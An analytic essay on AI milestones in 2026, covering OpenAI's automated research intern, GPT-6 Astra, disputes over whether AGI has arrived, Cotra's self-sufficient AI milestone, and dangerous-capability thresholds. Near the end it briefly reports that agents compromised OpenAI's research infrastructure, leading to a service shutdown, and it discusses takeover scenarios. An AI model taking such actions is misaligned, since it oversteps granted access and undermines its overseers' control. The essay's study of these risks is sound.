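These figures show that the agents had changed how people worked, but not how much research the agents could do. OpenAI's data on success rates are more relevant. Between January and July, agents generally became more successful at tasks of several lengths. *'We now have an AI research intern'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Tejal Patwardhan, a research lead at OpenAI, said on 29 September that the company's models were completing more than a third of day-long research tasks with no human help.

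Even so, a day is shorter than the "few days" in OpenAI's definition, and the company's figure for human interventions covers only tasks of four to eight hours. The definition also sets no success rate, so a system could be said to "carry out" three-day tasks whether it finished one in ten or nine in ten.

People still set the research priorities, judged which ideas and results to pursue, and decided whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. OpenAI's intern does not meet the condition for Etzioni's first canary, because people were still deciding what the machines should learn.

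Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that OpenAI judged its own work against a standard it had written itself. The data may well be accurate, but OpenAI had some freedom in deciding what counted as success and might have announced it even if the agents had been somewhat weaker. The announcement is therefore weaker evidence than the figures behind it. Gear Live recommends watching whether better models arrive faster than before. This is closer to what people want to know, but it would take longer to establish, and more computing power could also cause the speedup.

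The milestone matters because a feedback loop known as recursive self-improvement might follow it. OpenAI is working toward this but says it does not yet know how to get all the way there safely (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*).

OpenAI describes the March 2028 goal as an AI researcher that, under human supervision, can advance deep learning and research on making AI do what people intend. The September announcement reported "strong progress" but gave no test. OpenAI could make this a much better milestone by stating in advance how long the tasks will be, how often the system must succeed and how often a person may step in, and then letting outsiders check the results.

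### GPT-6 Astra and the claim that AGI has arrived

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, three days before it announced the research intern. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called the release the beginning of "the AGI era" and said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, then said that AGI had arrived. Within days, AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, pointed out that neither man had given a definition of AGI or a test for it.

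OpenAI and Microsoft had dropped the AGI clause from their contract in April, so Brockman's remark had no contractual effect. Nvidia sells the chips that developers use to train such models, so it benefits from excitement about them. Both men may still be right, but their claims are weak evidence.

Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark of unfamiliar environments, are much stronger evidence. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard software and 99.9% with OpenAI's adapter, which preserved its reasoning between requests. The lower score is better for comparing Astra with other companies' models, because they all had the same set-up. There is a good case for using the higher score to compare it with people, since human players remember what they were thinking, and keeping one's own reasoning is different from getting hints about the game.

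Astra also used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. This matters because ARC Prize wants to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills, and trying everything would have taken more actions. ARC Prize warns that even saturating ARC-AGI-3 would not prove that a system is AGI. Working out the rules of a small, unfamiliar environment is one important ability among many.

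AGI Society compared Astra with a long list of tests that researchers have proposed since Alan Turing's in 1950, and concluded that none is generally accepted. For some, including Turing's test and the Lovelace Test, the only evidence came from earlier GPT models. To pass the Lovelace Test, a machine must create something its designers cannot explain from its design. The list also includes ten very different tasks proposed by Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, who said success at eight or more would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. Marcus brought them up again in his response to Huang.

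AGI Society warns about combining the results of different systems. Around the time of Brockman's remark, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had found the proof, and Astra had put it into a form that a computer could check. A company could have one model brilliant at mathematics and another good at office work without having a general model.

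The experts Musser interviewed for *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* disagreed about more than Astra's abilities. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks AGI arrived with the first large language models. He treats generality as separate from level of ability. In his view, a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while an early language model was general but barely articulate. Joscha Bach, a veteran AGI researcher, thinks a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet to learn what it knows. Ben Goertzel, an AGI pioneer, has used Astra and finds that it does what he could do himself, faster but without a creative spark.

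Higher scores would do little to change either view. Agüera y Arcas holds that AGI arrived several years ago, so his view doesn't depend on them. Bach holds that it has not arrived, and he objects to how much a system consumes in order to learn. That objection could still apply to a model with full marks on every current benchmark.

### A goal with blurred edges

Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues conclude in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* that researchers should stop using AGI as a guiding goal because the idea is so disputed. They argue that the term creates an illusion of consensus, because people with quite different aims can all say they are working toward AGI. Vagueness also damages the science, because if nobody has specified what a system should be able to do, no experiment can show that it has failed, and almost any result can count as support after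 the fact.

Definitions of AGI also contain choices about values. OpenAI's charter measures AGI by economically valuable work, which makes market value part of the goal before anyone has argued that it should be. Developers can also use the promise of generality to put off hard decisions. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call this "generality debt", by analogy with a programmer's quick fix that must be cleaned up later. For example, a company that says its model will do everything can avoid specifying which tasks it must do safely.

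They recommend many specific goals, chosen by a wider range of people. If the field needs a single goal, they suggest "supporting and benefiting human beings". That goal is at least as vague as AGI, and people disagree even more about what benefits them. They argue much more convincingly for specific goals than for this replacement.

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving answers the complaint about vagueness differently. He compares AGI to a region whose edges blur only as one gets close. Someone driving from Edinburgh to London can choose the right road without knowing exactly where London begins. That question arises in the outer suburbs, where passengers may disagree about whether they have arrived or still have an hour to go.

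The disagreement in 2026 over whether AGI has arrived may itself be a sign of progress. In 2012, no existing system was AGI under any serious definition. Astra now qualifies under some definitions but not others, as one would expect if AI were on the borderline of AGI.

But that conclusion depends on all the definitions being met at about the same time, and some may not be. A system could match people on every test of thinking while robots still couldn't wire a house, and AGI in the economic sense might then arrive decades after AGI in the cognitive sense. Irving's reply works well for someone who has chosen a definition and is still far from meeting it. It doesn't help two people who have chosen different definitions, and they would do better to follow Blili-Hamelin and colleagues' advice and name the goals they have in mind.

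### Self-sufficient AI and dangerous abilities

Ajeya Cotra tries to avoid the term "AGI". In early 2026, after some commentators had said that Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, she proposed a more concrete milestone in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. She called it a *self-sufficient AI population*, meaning a set of AI systems and machines that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

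The AI systems would have to run the power stations, repair the buildings and replace worn-out robots. To grow, they would also have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build new data centres. Eventually they would run short of some material or source of energy and have to invent a substitute. Even those who say that AGI is already here don't think today's AI could do all this.

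Cotra thought such a population might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. She expects many people who believe we already have AGI to find that forecast absurd, and she counts this as an advantage of her milestone. People who disagree about whether machines could maintain the world's chip factories alone by 2036 expect very different futures, while people who disagree about whether Astra is AGI may only be defining the term differently.

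Her milestone is also directly relevant to the danger she studies, because AI systems that killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient would destroy themselves too. But they might take control earlier, while still relying on people for physical work, so she warns against waiting for self-sufficiency before taking precautions.

By Newman's standards, the milestone is clear and leaves little room for a degenerate solution, but nobody can run the test. Cotra expects an ambiguous period in which people still do odd jobs throughout the industry and no one knows whether the machines could manage without them. Observers could instead track parts of the industry, for example by measuring how long a chip factory or power station can run without staff.

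Governments and companies that need to know when to act can take a narrower approach and watch for particular dangerous abilities. Cremer and Whittlestone give the example of manipulating voters. If better software for judging the emotional tone of a text would make political bots more effective, regulators can monitor that research without a theory of general intelligence. Governments and companies can also decide in advance how to respond.

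Two events at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 show the difference between acting on a warning and acting after a compromise. On 20 July the company shut down a service that it used for training, after discovering that agents had already compromised its research infrastructure. On 7 August, almost a month before it released Astra to the public, it restricted the model to more secure research environments because preliminary evidence suggested that Astra might have "critical" abilities in cyberattack. That classification comes from the company's Preparedness Framework, which sets out dangerous abilities to test for and the safeguards they call for.

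The restriction affected one model and hardly slowed OpenAI's research overall. In the following week, computing power for the training and experiments OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2% for Astra-class models and rose by 17.2% for the others. The increase offset about 85% of the decrease. These figures imply that the total fell by about 2%.

Such thresholds share some of the weaknesses of the research intern milestone, because the company that sets them usually also does the testing. They also protect people only from dangers that someone has thought to list, and a more general system has more ways to cause harm that nobody listed.
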